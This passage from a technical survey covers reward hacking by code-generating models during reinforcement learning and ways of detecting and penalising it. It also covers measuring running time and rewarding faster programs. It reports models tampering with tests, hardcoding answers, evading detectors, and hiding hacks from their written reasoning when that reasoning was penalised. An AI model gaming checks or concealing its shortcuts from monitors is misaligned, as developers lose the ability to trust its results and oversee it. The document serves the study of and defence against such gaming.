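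Accuracy alone does not determine how well a detector works. The probe was only about 80% accurate during the penalty runs but prevented cheating completely, while the weakened detector, at 90% accuracy, allowed 15% cheating on average. This may be because the probe responds to an early sign of cheating, so the penalty also discourages what leads up to it. The judge was only about 50% accurate but caught roughly 85–95% of the cheating, so most of its mistakes were false positives. That would explain why it prevented cheating but also hindered learning.

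The benchmark also tested inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the loophole is acceptable and leaves this instruction out afterwards. This is meant to make the model associate cheating with the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit. Without the instruction, the model cheated little in some runs and almost all the time in others. The prompt that protected best against cheating also reduced problem-solving the most.

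### When a small penalty is enough

Countdown-Code gives a different ranking of the methods. Its task is to use arithmetic to combine a set of numbers into a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file that contains the test, so it can cheat by changing the target or by making the test always pass.

The mitigation experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to cheat by training on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, it cheated on 96.3% of problems. The table shows how several defences changed this rate.

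| Defence | Cheating | Problems genuinely solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to change the tests | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing the cheating examples before training | Near zero | About 78% |

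Removing the bad examples worked best, but it requires a reliable check of every example and helps only if the cheating came from the data. The penalty requires less information because all cheating in this environment involves changing a file, which a simple comparison with the original files detects.

Even these small penalties worked, probably because the model could solve most of the puzzles. A cheat with a penalty of 0.75 still earned 0.25, more than an honest failure. But if a group of eight contains four correct solutions, one cheat and three failures, the average reward is 0.53, so training discourages the cheat. If the other seven all fail, the cheat has the highest reward in the group and training reinforces it. The larger penalties worked better, but none of the penalties would be safe on a set of very hard tasks.

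Penalising tampering also reduced hardcoding, even though the penalty did not target it. As the penalty increased, the share of apparently successful solutions that looked like exploits fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. This is some of the most direct evidence that a penalty can reduce hardcoding, although it comes from a single model.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, provide further evidence that cheating depends on how often honest attempts earn reward. They let two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, rewrite the test function for LeetCode problems. At first the models wrote replacement tests that their own programs failed. The models then went back to honest attempts, but solved few of the problems. After about 25 steps they returned to cheating, this time with "tests" that only printed a message and could not fail.

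When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to cheating. Choosing tasks the policy can sometimes solve may therefore reduce gaming before any penalty applies.

### Discounting reward with the model's activations

Wu and Tang's defence, Advantage Modification, uses the model's activations without needing labelled examples of cheating. It works as follows.

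1. Take pairs of sentences that differ in whether the speaker is taking an illegitimate shortcut. One pair is about closing support tickets without fixing the problem, as opposed to fixing it properly. None of the pairs is about code.
2. Record the model's activations for each sentence and average the differences within 60 pairs. The result is a direction in the space of activations that represents shortcuts.
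3. Measure how far each rollout's activations lie along this direction, and convert this into z, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average.
4. Reduce the reward of every rollout with a positive z, then calculate the GRPO advantages as usual.

The more successful of two versions multiplies the reward of those rollouts by

1 − α · sigmoid(z)

where α sets the strength and the sigmoid function rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1 as z grows. A rollout that passes its tests earns 3.5. With α = 1, a cheat with z = 1 keeps 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for a program that compiles but fails. With α = 2, it receives −1.62.

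That difference probably explains why the cheating rate for Phi-4-mini was 84.0% with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2. With α = 1, the penalty reduced the reward for cheating but still left it worthwhile. The table compares α = 2 with other forms of training. Wu and Tang measured cheating when the model had access to the test function, and problem-solving when it did not.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheating | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
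|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to the tests during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The method beat the judge on both measures and worked on two Qwen3 models. But removing the access worked much better than any penalty, as the last row shows. Wu and Tang agree that restricting permissions is generally simpler, and say they left the tests open to make cheating easy to study. Developers who can isolate the grader should do that first and use penalties only for gaming that isolation cannot stop, such as hardcoding visible tests.

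With α = 2, this formula removes the whole reward from any rollout even slightly above its group's average, including a correct program in a group with no cheating. Such false positives should be a serious problem, but when Wu and Tang applied the method to training without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini's score fell only from 15.2% to 15.0%. They do not explain why the drop was so small.

### Checking the task and the whole run

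The Qwen Team used two defences in training on real software projects, one for bad tasks and one for bad behaviour.

The first is a quality judge, an agent that explores the project before training and decides whether the description is clear and whether the tests match it. Deciding whether the tests match is harder, and the judge's best recall on it was 87%, with 76% precision, when it could also read the gold patch. Training on the tasks that passed the judge improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

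The Qwen Team also found that tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty. Removing faulty tasks takes away an incentive to cheat without the risk of penalising a legitimate solution.

The second defence is a monitor that reads the record of each run. The Qwen Team based it on a review of Qwen-Turbo's rollouts. The overall pass rate was 59.99%, and the full results are below.

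| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate | Difference from overall rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Tampering with expected test results | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Tailoring the change to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
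| Retrieving the existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |

The Qwen Team concludes that its earlier security measures, such as deleting later commits from the project's history, had removed much of the benefit of the first five behaviours. Actively searching for the answer still helped. However, all the correlations with success are weak, and the strongest is −0.113.

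The table also cannot rule out that hardcoding earns more reward than honest attempts. GRPO compares rollouts on the same task, while the table averages over all tasks. If the policy overfits to visible tests mainly on tasks where honest attempts pass 10% of the time, a pass rate of 51.62% is a strong incentive to overfit.

The monitor logs commands, network requests, file edits and the final change, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix on GitHub. A match triggers a penalty. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of new runs and adds any new shortcuts it finds to the list. The following results are for a different version of Qwen-Turbo, trained with and without the monitor. A solution that passes the tests counts as "hacked" if it triggers the monitor and "clean" if it doesn't.

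| Benchmark | Clean: without monitor | Clean: with monitor | Hacked: without monitor | Hacked: with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

The total share of passing solutions fell from about 69% to 61%, while the clean share rose by half. A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated more. Without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training even as clean performance dropped sharply.

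The same monitor set the penalties and measured the result, so any solution using a shortcut it missed counts as clean. The fall from 28.57% to 0.56% shows only that the policy triggered the monitor far less often. Some of the gain in clean solutions could come from shortcuts that were not on the list.

### When a penalty teaches concealment

A penalty discourages whatever the detector flags. The policy can avoid the penalty by solving the task as intended or by gaming the tests in a way the detector misses.

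The Qwen3-4B benchmark contains hints of this. In the runs where cheating broke out, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 points over the course of training, while in the other runs it changed little. In one run with the judge, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens (word fragments) on average, and the judge was right on far fewer than half of the longest ones. In a run with the probe, the code that escaped detection seemed to contain more comments, including misleading ones. There were too few such runs to show that the policy had learned to evade detection. The detectors may just have been less accurate on unfamiliar answers.

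Google published clearer evidence in October 2026 alongside its Gemini 4 Argon model, in Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that did not contribute to any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. According to a passage of the report quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

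If the signs in the solutions track the true number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by the language in the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the reward, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop discussing hacking in the penalised run, though the evidence is only one pair of small runs. OpenAI researchers had reported a related result in 2025, in which a model under strong training pressure kept cheating while hiding its intentions in its reasoning.

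Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers can instead base penalties on evidence that is harder to disguise, such as a changed test file or a failed hidden test. The reasoning then remains useful for finding new kinds of gaming, provided developers use what it reveals to improve tests and graders rather than to penalise the admission directly. Developers also need at least one detector that never affects the reward, so that the policy is not trained to avoid it.

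## Measuring how running time grows with input size

Many coding tasks specify a time limit as well as the required output. The following program solves the largest-sum task correctly by trying every run of consecutive elements.

```
# Correct but slow
def largest_sum(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        total = 0
        for x in xs[i:]:
            total += x
            best = max(best, total)
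    return best
```

For a list of n numbers, the inner loop runs n(n + 1)/2 times. That is 6 times for a list of three numbers and about 5 billion times for a list of 100,000. The correct program shown earlier goes through the list once, so it needs only about 100,000 steps for the longer list.

Asymptotic running time describes how the number of steps grows as the input grows, ignoring constant factors and smaller terms. The brute-force program above is quadratic, written O(n²), because its steps grow with the square of the list's length. The one-pass program is linear, or O(n). More exactly, a running time T(n) grows like a function h(n) if there are positive constants c and C such that, for every large enough n,

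c · h(n) ≤ T(n) ≤ C · h(n)

Strictly, O(n²) is only an upper bound, so a linear-time program is also O(n²). Programmers usually mean the tightest bound that fits, and usually for the worst case, which is the slowest input of each size.

| Growth | Steps at n = 1,000 | Steps at n = 100,000 | Increase when n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, O(1) | 1 | 1 | ×1 |
| Linear, O(n) | 1,000 | 100,000 | ×2 |
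| O(n log n), typical of sorting | about 10,000 | about 1.7 million | about ×2.1 near a million |
| Quadratic, O(n²) | 1 million | 10 billion | ×4 |

### How common slow positives are

Li and colleagues checked CodeContests by hand and found that, with the generated tests, 42% of accepted programs were slow positives (correct but too slow for the task's limits) and only 4% were wrong. With the original tests, 26% were slow positives. The generated tests removed most of the wrong programs, leaving slow ones as the larger problem.

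With only 50 programs, the true share of slow positives could be between about 29% and 56%. A high share is to be expected, though, because the suites lacked large inputs.

### Large inputs with a time limit

The simplest check runs the program on a large input and stops it after a set time. Suppose Python executes ten million loop steps a second. On a list of 100,000 numbers, the one-pass program would take about 0.01 seconds and the brute-force program more than eight minutes, so almost any reasonable limit would separate them.

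Contest organisers choose the maximum input size and the time limit together, so that the intended method finishes in time but slower ones don't. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task with up to 300,000 items and a one-second limit. This task needs an O(n log n) method, since a quadratic one would take roughly 100 billion operations.

The check becomes unreliable when the input is too small. With 2,000 numbers, the brute-force program takes 0.2 seconds and passes a one-second limit. The right limit also depends on the programming language. If C++ runs the same loop 100 times faster than Python, a brute-force program that takes 20 seconds on 20,000 numbers in Python takes 0.2 seconds in C++, so a one-second limit rejects only the Python version. Chambon and colleagues note that the limits in contest datasets can be badly set for a particular language.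 A grader can reduce the problem by timing the reference solution in the same language on the same machine and allowing several times as long.

### Fitting a growth curve

A time limit checks a program's speed at one input size. Timing the program at several sizes shows how its running time grows, and this growth does not depend on the speed of the machine.

The quickest way to measure growth is to double the input size and divide the new running time by the old one. A ratio near 1 suggests constant time, a ratio near 2 suggests linear time, and a ratio near 4 suggests quadratic time. For n log n, the ratio is 2(1 + 1/log₂ n), which is 2.2 at n = 1,000 and 2.1 at n = 1,000,000.

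Timing noise easily hides the difference between ratios of 2 and 2.1. If each measurement can be off by 3%, a linear program can show any ratio from about 1.88 to 2.12. Linear and quadratic growth can be distinguished despite much more noise. A wider range of input sizes makes it easier to distinguish linear from n log n growth. Between n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, a linear running time grows 1,000-fold and an n log n one 2,000-fold.

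A grader can use all the timings at once by fitting candidate functions to them. For each candidate h(n), it finds the values of a and b that bring a + b · h(n) closest to the measured times, where a is the fixed time taken by steps such as starting the program. Times in the following made-up example are in milliseconds.

| List length | Measured | Best linear fit | Best n log n fit | Best quadratic fit |
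|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 17.2 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 20.7 | 20.4 | 20.3 |
| 4,000 | 41 | 40.5 | 39.5 | 32.6 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 82.0 |

The squared errors sum to 0.8 for the linear fit, 3.2 for n log n and 113 for the quadratic. The program is clearly not quadratic, but if the third measurement had been 39 instead of 41, n log n would have fitted better than linear.

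Counting steps instead of seconds avoids most of this noise. Goldsmith, Aiken and Wilkerson did this with Trend Profiler, a tool they published in 2007. A draft of their paper, *Empirical Computational Complexity*, explains that the tool counts how many times each block of a C or C++ program runs, then fits a straight line or a power law, a · nᵇ, to the counts. For a simple sorting method whose comparison runs exactly n(n − 1)/2 times, the fitted power law was 0.45 · n^2.02.

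Even when the counts are exact, a fitted power law can predict poorly because it cannot represent n log n. For a standard sorting function, the tool fitted 1.5 · n^1.16, which predicted about 68 million comparisons at four million items. The true number was about 43 million.

The results also depend on how the tester defines size. In one test, Goldsmith and colleagues measured the size of a list by the bytes in its text file. Longer lists contained larger numbers, which have more digits, so the file grew faster than the list. As a result, a quadratic program appeared to grow as n^1.78.

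### How BigO(Bench) measures growth

BigO(Bench) is a benchmark of how well language models understand and control the running time and memory use of code. Chambon and colleagues, mostly at Meta, built a tool for it that estimates how any Python program's running time and memory use grow with input size. They used the tool to label about 1.19 million human solutions to 3,105 contest problems with these estimates.

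1. **Split the input into variables.** Contest programs read one block of text, so a language model first writes code that breaks the text into named parts, such as a number and a list, and can put them back together. Several attempts per problem produced working code for 82% of problems.
2. **Expand the input.** Starting from one example, the tool makes each variable larger, by itself and together with others, using several methods such as repetition and random values. The largest inputs are about 3,000 times the original size, often well beyond the limits in the task description.
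3. **Run the program.** Each run takes place in its own sandbox, where a profiler records time and memory. The tool repeats every measurement ten times and normally keeps the shortest time, because interference from other processes makes a program slower, not faster.
4. **Fit the candidates.** For each candidate function, non-negative least squares finds the coefficients that give the smallest total squared error. The coefficients cannot be negative, since no part of a program takes less than zero time.
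5. **Prefer simpler functions.** The tool adds a penalty to the error that is smaller for simpler functions. Without the penalty, a complicated function could win by fitting the noise. The tool also drops terms that contribute almost nothing, so n² plus a tiny multiple of n becomes O(n²).
6. **Combine the results.** Every choice of variables and expansion method gives its own curve, and the tool merges them into one label. Growing two variables separately and then together lets it distinguish n + m from n × m.

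Choices in the fitting stage can change many of the labels. On 640 test programs, switching off the penalty for complicated functions changed about 11% of the labels, and switching off a correction for the first measurement, which includes Python's warm-up time, changed about 40%.

Chambon and colleagues compared the labels with ones a person had assigned to 125 programs for time and 125 for memory. The two sets of labels matched for 84% of the programs on time and 82% on memory. With samples of this size, the true rates could be about 78–90% and 75–89%. The comparison excluded programs with unstable or unlikely labels, so accuracy on arbitrary programs may be lower.

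On most problems, the tool failed to return a label for fewer than 30% of the solutions, but on 4.5% of problems it failed for more than 90%, because of faulty input-splitting code or cases that its tests did not cover.

In three runs over the same 12,800 programs written by a model, any two runs gave the same growth rate about 97% of the time. Among the disagreements, 114 were between linear and n log n, as the doubling ratio would suggest, but 69 were between linear and quadratic.

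Most of the 16% disagreement with human labels is therefore probably systematic, with the tool misclassifying the same patterns each time. This does little harm in a benchmark, where the same errors apply to every model. It would be more serious in training, because a policy can learn to repeat any program that a grader consistently scores incorrectly.

Large inputs mattered more than repeated measurements. With one measurement at each size instead of ten, the tool reproduced 96.6% of its original labels using about a tenth of the compute. Keeping all ten measurements but capping inputs at 32 times the original size took about the same reduced amount of compute and reproduced only 44.4%.

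### What running time reveals about hardcoding

Running-time checks catch some kinds of test gaming and miss others. The table shows their results on five programs for the largest-sum task when the grader uses only timing.

| Program | Growth | Time limit on a large list | Growth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one pass | Linear | Passes | As expected |
| Brute force | Quadratic | Fails | Too steep |
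| Always returns 0 | Constant | Passes | Too flat |
| Lookup table | Linear | Passes | As expected |
| Plausible but wrong | Linear | Passes | As expected |

A flat curve is strong evidence of test gaming here because no correct program can take constant time. A correct program has to read every number, since changing one it skipped could change the answer. This reasoning applies only to tasks whose running time must grow with input size. Checking whether a number lies between two others takes constant time, so a correct program would also produce a flat curve.

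Measuring how running time grows does not detect the lookup table, because the table has to read the whole input to look it up. In the earlier example, `answers.get(tuple(xs), 0)` copies the list and then computes a hash from every element, and both operations take linear time. The genuine solution also takes linear time, so the two curves have the same shape. The table would probably be faster by a constant factor, but so would a genuine solution that used an optimised numerical library.

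If solving the task properly takes more than linear time, a lookup table could be detected because its running time grows too slowly. For sorting, however, this requires distinguishing linear from n log n growth, which is hard to do from timings. Where the expected method is quadratic, the difference would be easy to see, but a policy that had found a faster algorithm would look the same as one that had stored the answers.

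The grader has to check the answers on the large inputs as well as the times, because a completely wrong program can still have the right running time. When Chambon and colleagues asked the model Codestral 22B for solutions with a particular running time, 29.5% of its attempts had the requested growth but failed the tests. Some of these had crashed at the start, which the tool records as constant time.

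Large inputs also make hardcoding harder. A list of 100,000 integers between −100 and 100 takes at least about 96 kilobytes to store, and a policy would have to write far more text than that to include it in a program. If the task is to sort the list, the stored answer is just as long. But the answer to the largest-sum task is a single number, and a program could identify the test from the list's length and first few elements. Large inputs are therefore a weak protection when answers are short and the policy can find them out.

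BigO(Bench) defends more directly against one kind of stored table by expanding inputs beyond the maximum size given in the task description. In preliminary experiments, Chambon and colleagues noticed that some models exploited this maximum, which could let them list or precompute the cases within it instead of writing a general algorithm. Such a program can fail on larger inputs.

In ordinary training tasks, this rule would reject correct programs, because an honest program may also rely on the stated limits, for instance by preparing a table of all the prime numbers it could need. Chambon and colleagues avoid the problem by telling models to assume that inputs can grow indefinitely.

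### Searching for slow inputs

Many programs are fast on typical inputs but slow on rare ones. Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes about n log n steps on a randomly ordered list, but simple versions take about n² on a list that is already nearly sorted. A grader that times one of these simple versions only on random lists will report n log n, no matter how many it tries.

BigO(Bench) has the same weakness. It labels each program with the worst growth measured on the inputs it generated, so the true worst case may be worse. Its appendix gives the example of a Python program that adds whole numbers to a set. This normally takes linear time, but it becomes quadratic if the numbers are chosen to collide in the set's internal table, and random expansion will essentially never produce such numbers.

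AutoCode builds slow cases from a model's knowledge of common inefficient methods, but software can also search for them. A fuzzer can run a program repeatedly, making small random changes to the input and keeping those that make the program do more work. *SlowFuzz* (2017) describes a tool that uses this evolutionary search and needs no knowledge of what the program is for. The tool found inputs that made the file decompressor bzip2 300 times slower, and others that caused large numbers of hash collisions in real PHP applications.

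A search guided only by the total amount of work can settle on one slow part of a program and miss others. *PerfFuzz* (Lemieux, Padhye and colleagues, 2018) counts how often each location in the program runs and tries to increase each count separately. On four C programs, its inputs ran the busiest branch 5 to 69 times as often as inputs from earlier methods.

A single slow input does not show how running time grows, so Wei, Chen and colleagues (2018) search for a pattern that can produce slow inputs of any size. A pattern consists of a starting input and a rule for making it longer, such as starting with [0] and repeatedly adding a copy of the last element. Timing the program on the inputs a pattern produces shows how its running time grows in a bad case rather than a typical one.

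All these searches run the program many times, so repeating them for every rollout takes a lot of compute. A developer could run them in advance on a collection of slow programs and add the inputs they find to the test suite, but a policy might later write a program that is slow on different inputs. Any input the searches find must also pass the validator.

### Built-in functions and hidden thresholds

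The number of loops in a program is a poor guide to its running time, because a single built-in operation can take many steps. Li and colleagues show an AlphaCode solution that compares two strings by repeatedly removing the first letter from a list. Python shifts all the remaining letters each time, as Chambon and colleagues explain, so the total work grows quadratically even though the program appears to go through the letters once. Computers shift memory very quickly, so a program like this may still finish in time at the task's maximum of 100,000 letters.

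Built-in operations can also be faster than they look. Python can usually extend a string in place, so a loop that adds letters one at a time runs in linear time, even though it appears to copy the whole string at every step. If another variable still refers to the old string, Python has to copy it, and the loop becomes quadratic. Timing captures these effects, but counting the lines that run would miss them, and a language model that judges the code by reading it could easily miss them too.

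Measurements at small sizes can also be misleading because a large linear term can hide a quadratic one. Suppose a program takes 100,000n + n² steps. When n goes from 1,000 to 2,000, the time grows by a factor of 2.02, so the program looks linear. From 10,000 to 20,000, the factor is 2.18, which could pass for n log n. The quadratic term becomes obvious only from about n = 100,000, where doubling n triples the time.

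Some differences in growth rate never show up in measured running times. The best bound for union-find, a standard data structure for tracking which items belong to the same group, is slightly worse than linear, but the extra factor stays below 4 for any input a computer could ever process.

A program can also change its method at a certain input size, sometimes for good reason. Python, for example, multiplies very large numbers by a different method from smaller ones. But a program could also use the one-pass method for lists of up to a million numbers and brute force for longer ones, and no test on lists of up to that length would reveal it. The programs in EvilGenie that guessed the answer for large inputs did something similar. They would pass any time limit because guessing is fast, so the grader has to check their answers on inputs large enough to trigger the guessing.

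### Why no check can be perfect

No method of analysing code can determine the running time of every program. Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, proves this for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If T(n) is at least n + 1 for every input size n, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary multi-tape machine always finishes within T(n) steps. Nor can any algorithm decide whether an arbitrary machine runs in constant, polynomial or exponential time.

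The proof uses the halting problem, the long-established result that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program eventually stops. It goes as follows.

1. Take any program H that needs no input.
2. Build a new program that, given an input of length n, runs H for n + 1 steps and then stops. If H finishes before that, the new program enters an endless loop instead.
3. If H never finishes, the new program always stops after n + 1 steps, so it runs in linear time. If H finishes after a million steps, the new program runs forever on every input of a million characters or more.
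4. An algorithm that could decide whether the new program runs in linear time could therefore decide whether H ever finishes, which is impossible.

The new program is an extreme case of a hidden threshold. It behaves well up to a certain input size, but no general method can calculate that size or determine whether it exists.

The theorem shows that no method works for every program, but analysis can still succeed on many ordinary ones. Chambon and colleagues cite SPEED, a 2009 tool that works out limits on running time from the source code without running it. Its developers reported precise limits for more than half of the loops they had seen in practice.

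The theorem also concerns inputs of unlimited length, whereas most coding tasks state a maximum. A maximum makes the number of inputs finite, so a grader could in principle time the program on all of them. But there are 201^100,000 lists of 100,000 whole numbers between −100 and 100, so in practice the result still depends on whether the grader tries inputs that make the program slow.

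## Using running time in the reward

A time limit does not distinguish between programs that finish within it. To train a policy to write faster code, developers can also give faster programs a higher reward. Measured running time then affects the reward, so timing errors can change what the policy learns.

### Why speed makes a difficult reward

Timing noise does more harm in a reward than in a one-off check. Suppose all eight rollouts for a task are copies of the same correct program. Seven receive a speed-based reward of 0.90, and the eighth receives 0.91 because the machine was less busy. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the eighth copy gets an advantage of +2.65, whether the difference is 0.01 or 0.001. A lone correct program among seven failures would get the same advantage.

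Real timings can vary far more than that. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study by some of the researchers behind BigO(Bench), cites an earlier finding that noise alone could make identical code look 1.91 times as fast. The original CodeContests tests take only 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second can hide the difference between a fast program and a slow one.

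Speed is worth comparing only among correct programs, and a group may contain only one or none. Chambon and colleagues found that when a program had to be both correct and fast to earn a reward, 40–50% of groups could have no differences in reward early in training, so the policy could learn nothing from them.

Wrong programs are often the fastest because they can skip the work, like the one that always returns 0 for the largest-sum task.

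### Gated and additive rewards

An additive reward scores correctness and speed separately and adds the two scores. A gated reward includes the speed score only if the program passes every test. In the table, a program scores 1 for passing every test and between 0 and 1 for speed.

| Program | Correctness | Speed | Additive reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
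| Brute force | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Always returns 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The additive reward gives the program that always returns 0 almost as much as the brute-force one. Like partial credit for tests passed, it is most harmful on hard tasks, where a group may contain no correct program and the fastest wrong one gets the highest reward. The gate is better here because it sets every reward in such a group to 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

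*Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (2026), by the Nanbeige LLM Lab at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes a small model trained with a gated reward:

R = R_format + R_correctness, if any test fails

R = R_format + R_correctness + R_time, if every test passes

Here R_format is the reward for following the required format, and R_correctness is the share of tests passed. R_time is based on a judge model's prediction of how the program's running time grows with input size, rather than on measured running time. The judge compares this prediction with the best growth rate known for the task.

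The lab trained the model on correctness first and added R_time in a second stage. For that stage it chose tasks where one to five of eight rollouts already reached the target growth rate, so that most groups would contain programs worth comparing. R_time then rose substantially while correctness kept improving slightly. The policy evidently learned to satisfy the judge without losing correctness, but these curves do not show how much the gate contributed.

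Restricting the speed reward to programs that pass every test is only as reliable as the tests themselves. A lookup table that passes them all also receives the speed reward, and it may well run faster than a genuine solution. The two would receive the same reward if speed were ignored, so rewarding speed can give successful hardcoding a higher reward than a genuine solution.

Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, used an additive reward to train a model that improves existing programs. The correctness part pays 1 for repairing a broken program, 0.5 for keeping a working one correct, −0.5 for leaving a broken one broken and −1 for breaking a working one. Leaving out a tiny constant and a cap on extreme values, the speed part is

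speed reward = tanh((old time − new time) / old time)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. A program that finishes almost instantly earns about 0.76, and one that takes twice as long as the original earns −0.76. If the two parts have equal weight, a rewrite that breaks a working program but finishes almost instantly earns −0.24, slightly more than the −0.26 for a correct rewrite that takes twice as long.

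Training raised the share of tasks solved from 47% to 62%, and the model's likelihood of beating human submissions on efficiency from 31% to 45%. But Chambon and colleagues point out that the share of solutions slower than every human reference also rose, from 0.33% to 7.33%. On Afterburner's 300 test tasks, that would be an increase from 1 solution to 22.

Some of these slow programs may come from tasks that the model could not solve before. Repairing a broken program earns a reward of 1, which outweighs the penalty for doubling its running time. A gate would not prevent this, since it still rewards correct programs that are slow.

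### Making measured speed usable

Chambon and colleagues wanted to train a policy that writes fast programs without seeing an earlier version or its running time. They rebuilt the tests, the timing system and the reward.

1. **Separate the tests.** Starting from CodeContests, they added about 430,000 correctness tests and 353,000 optimisation tests with large inputs. They kept only inputs on which trusted human solutions agreed. A program may run out of time on an optimisation test and still count as correct, but a wrong answer or a crash counts as a failure. This removes the benefit of guessing on the timed inputs.
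2. **Keep tasks where speed varies.** The resulting dataset, DMC-Optim, has 2,723 problems. On 1,302 of them, the running times of correct human solutions differ enough to rank programs by speed. The original tests met this standard on at most 3.8% of problems, and the optimisation tests on 48.2%.
3. **Time programs on isolated machines.** Programs that run on the training machines compete with the policy for processor time. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs there, their ranking against human solutions moved by an average of 41.2 percentage points. They therefore used a separate cluster that isolates each program, and corrected for changes in the cluster's own speed. Repeated measurements then moved the scores by only about 3 points.
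4. **Choose where speed enters.** A limit can apply before, during or after execution, as described below.

- **Before execution**, the grader selects which optimisation tests to run, for instance only those that human solutions finish in under 2 seconds on average, and applies a matching time limit.
- **During execution**, it stops any test that exceeds a strict limit, such as 0.5 seconds.
- **After execution**, it ranks the program's time on each test against human solutions and averages the ranks. The program earns the reward if it is correct and its average falls in, say, the top 30%.

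They also stopped dividing GRPO's advantages by the standard deviation, so that a single timing fluctuation would carry less weight. To avoid wasting expensive training runs, they first tested each reward on human-written solutions and dropped any reward that failed to separate good programs from bad ones.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B on 302 held-out problems. Each figure is the share of programs that were correct and at least as fast as the stated share of human solutions.

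| Training | Correct at any speed | Top 50% | Top 30% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Correctness only, all new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| Simple speed reward, original tests | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| Simple speed reward, new tests | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% | 3.6% |
| Before: tests under 2 seconds | 46.9% | 29.2% | 17.4% | 5.7% |
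| During: 0.5-second limit | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% | 5.5% |
| After: top 30% of human solutions | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% | 6.0% |

The simple reward was higher for programs with a shorter average running time, but only if they were correct. It barely helped on the original tests. Compared with correctness-only training, it gained about one point in the top 50% with the new tests but lost nearly four points of correctness.

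The three more careful rewards did much better, with only small differences between them. A single training run's top-50% score can vary by about 1.4 points either way, so human ranking's 1.9-point lead over a plain 0.5-second limit could be chance. The choice of limit matters more. A 2-second limit during execution gave a top-50% score of only 22.1%, while limits based on human times for each test sharply reduced correctness.

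Chambon and colleagues also compared ways of combining correctness and speed. The next table uses ranking against human solutions and adds results for CWM 32B, a larger coding model from Meta.

| Reward | 7B: correct | 7B: top 50% | 32B: correct | 32B: top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid only if correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% | 70.2% | 50.4% |
| Some for correct, more if also fast | 47.6% | 29.8% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
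| Additive | 35.8% | 25.4% | 68.3% | 49.9% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% | – | – |

The additive reward lowered the 7B model's correctness by about ten points but the 32B model's by only about two. The larger model writes fewer wrong programs, so training probably has fewer chances to reinforce wrong programs that run fast. Pass-or-fail rewards also worked better than smoothly varying ones, as in some correctness training. Chambon and colleagues think the coarser signal filters out timing noise.

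For CWM 32B, the share of programs that were correct and in the top 50% rose from 30.7% with standard training to 50.4%, and the share in the top 30% rose from 13.7% to 30.9%. Correctness barely changed. On LiveCodeBench, the new model's median correct program was faster in 82.9% of comparisons, but pass@1 fell from 56.4% to 53.9%, mostly on hard problems. The extra tests made training about 25% longer.

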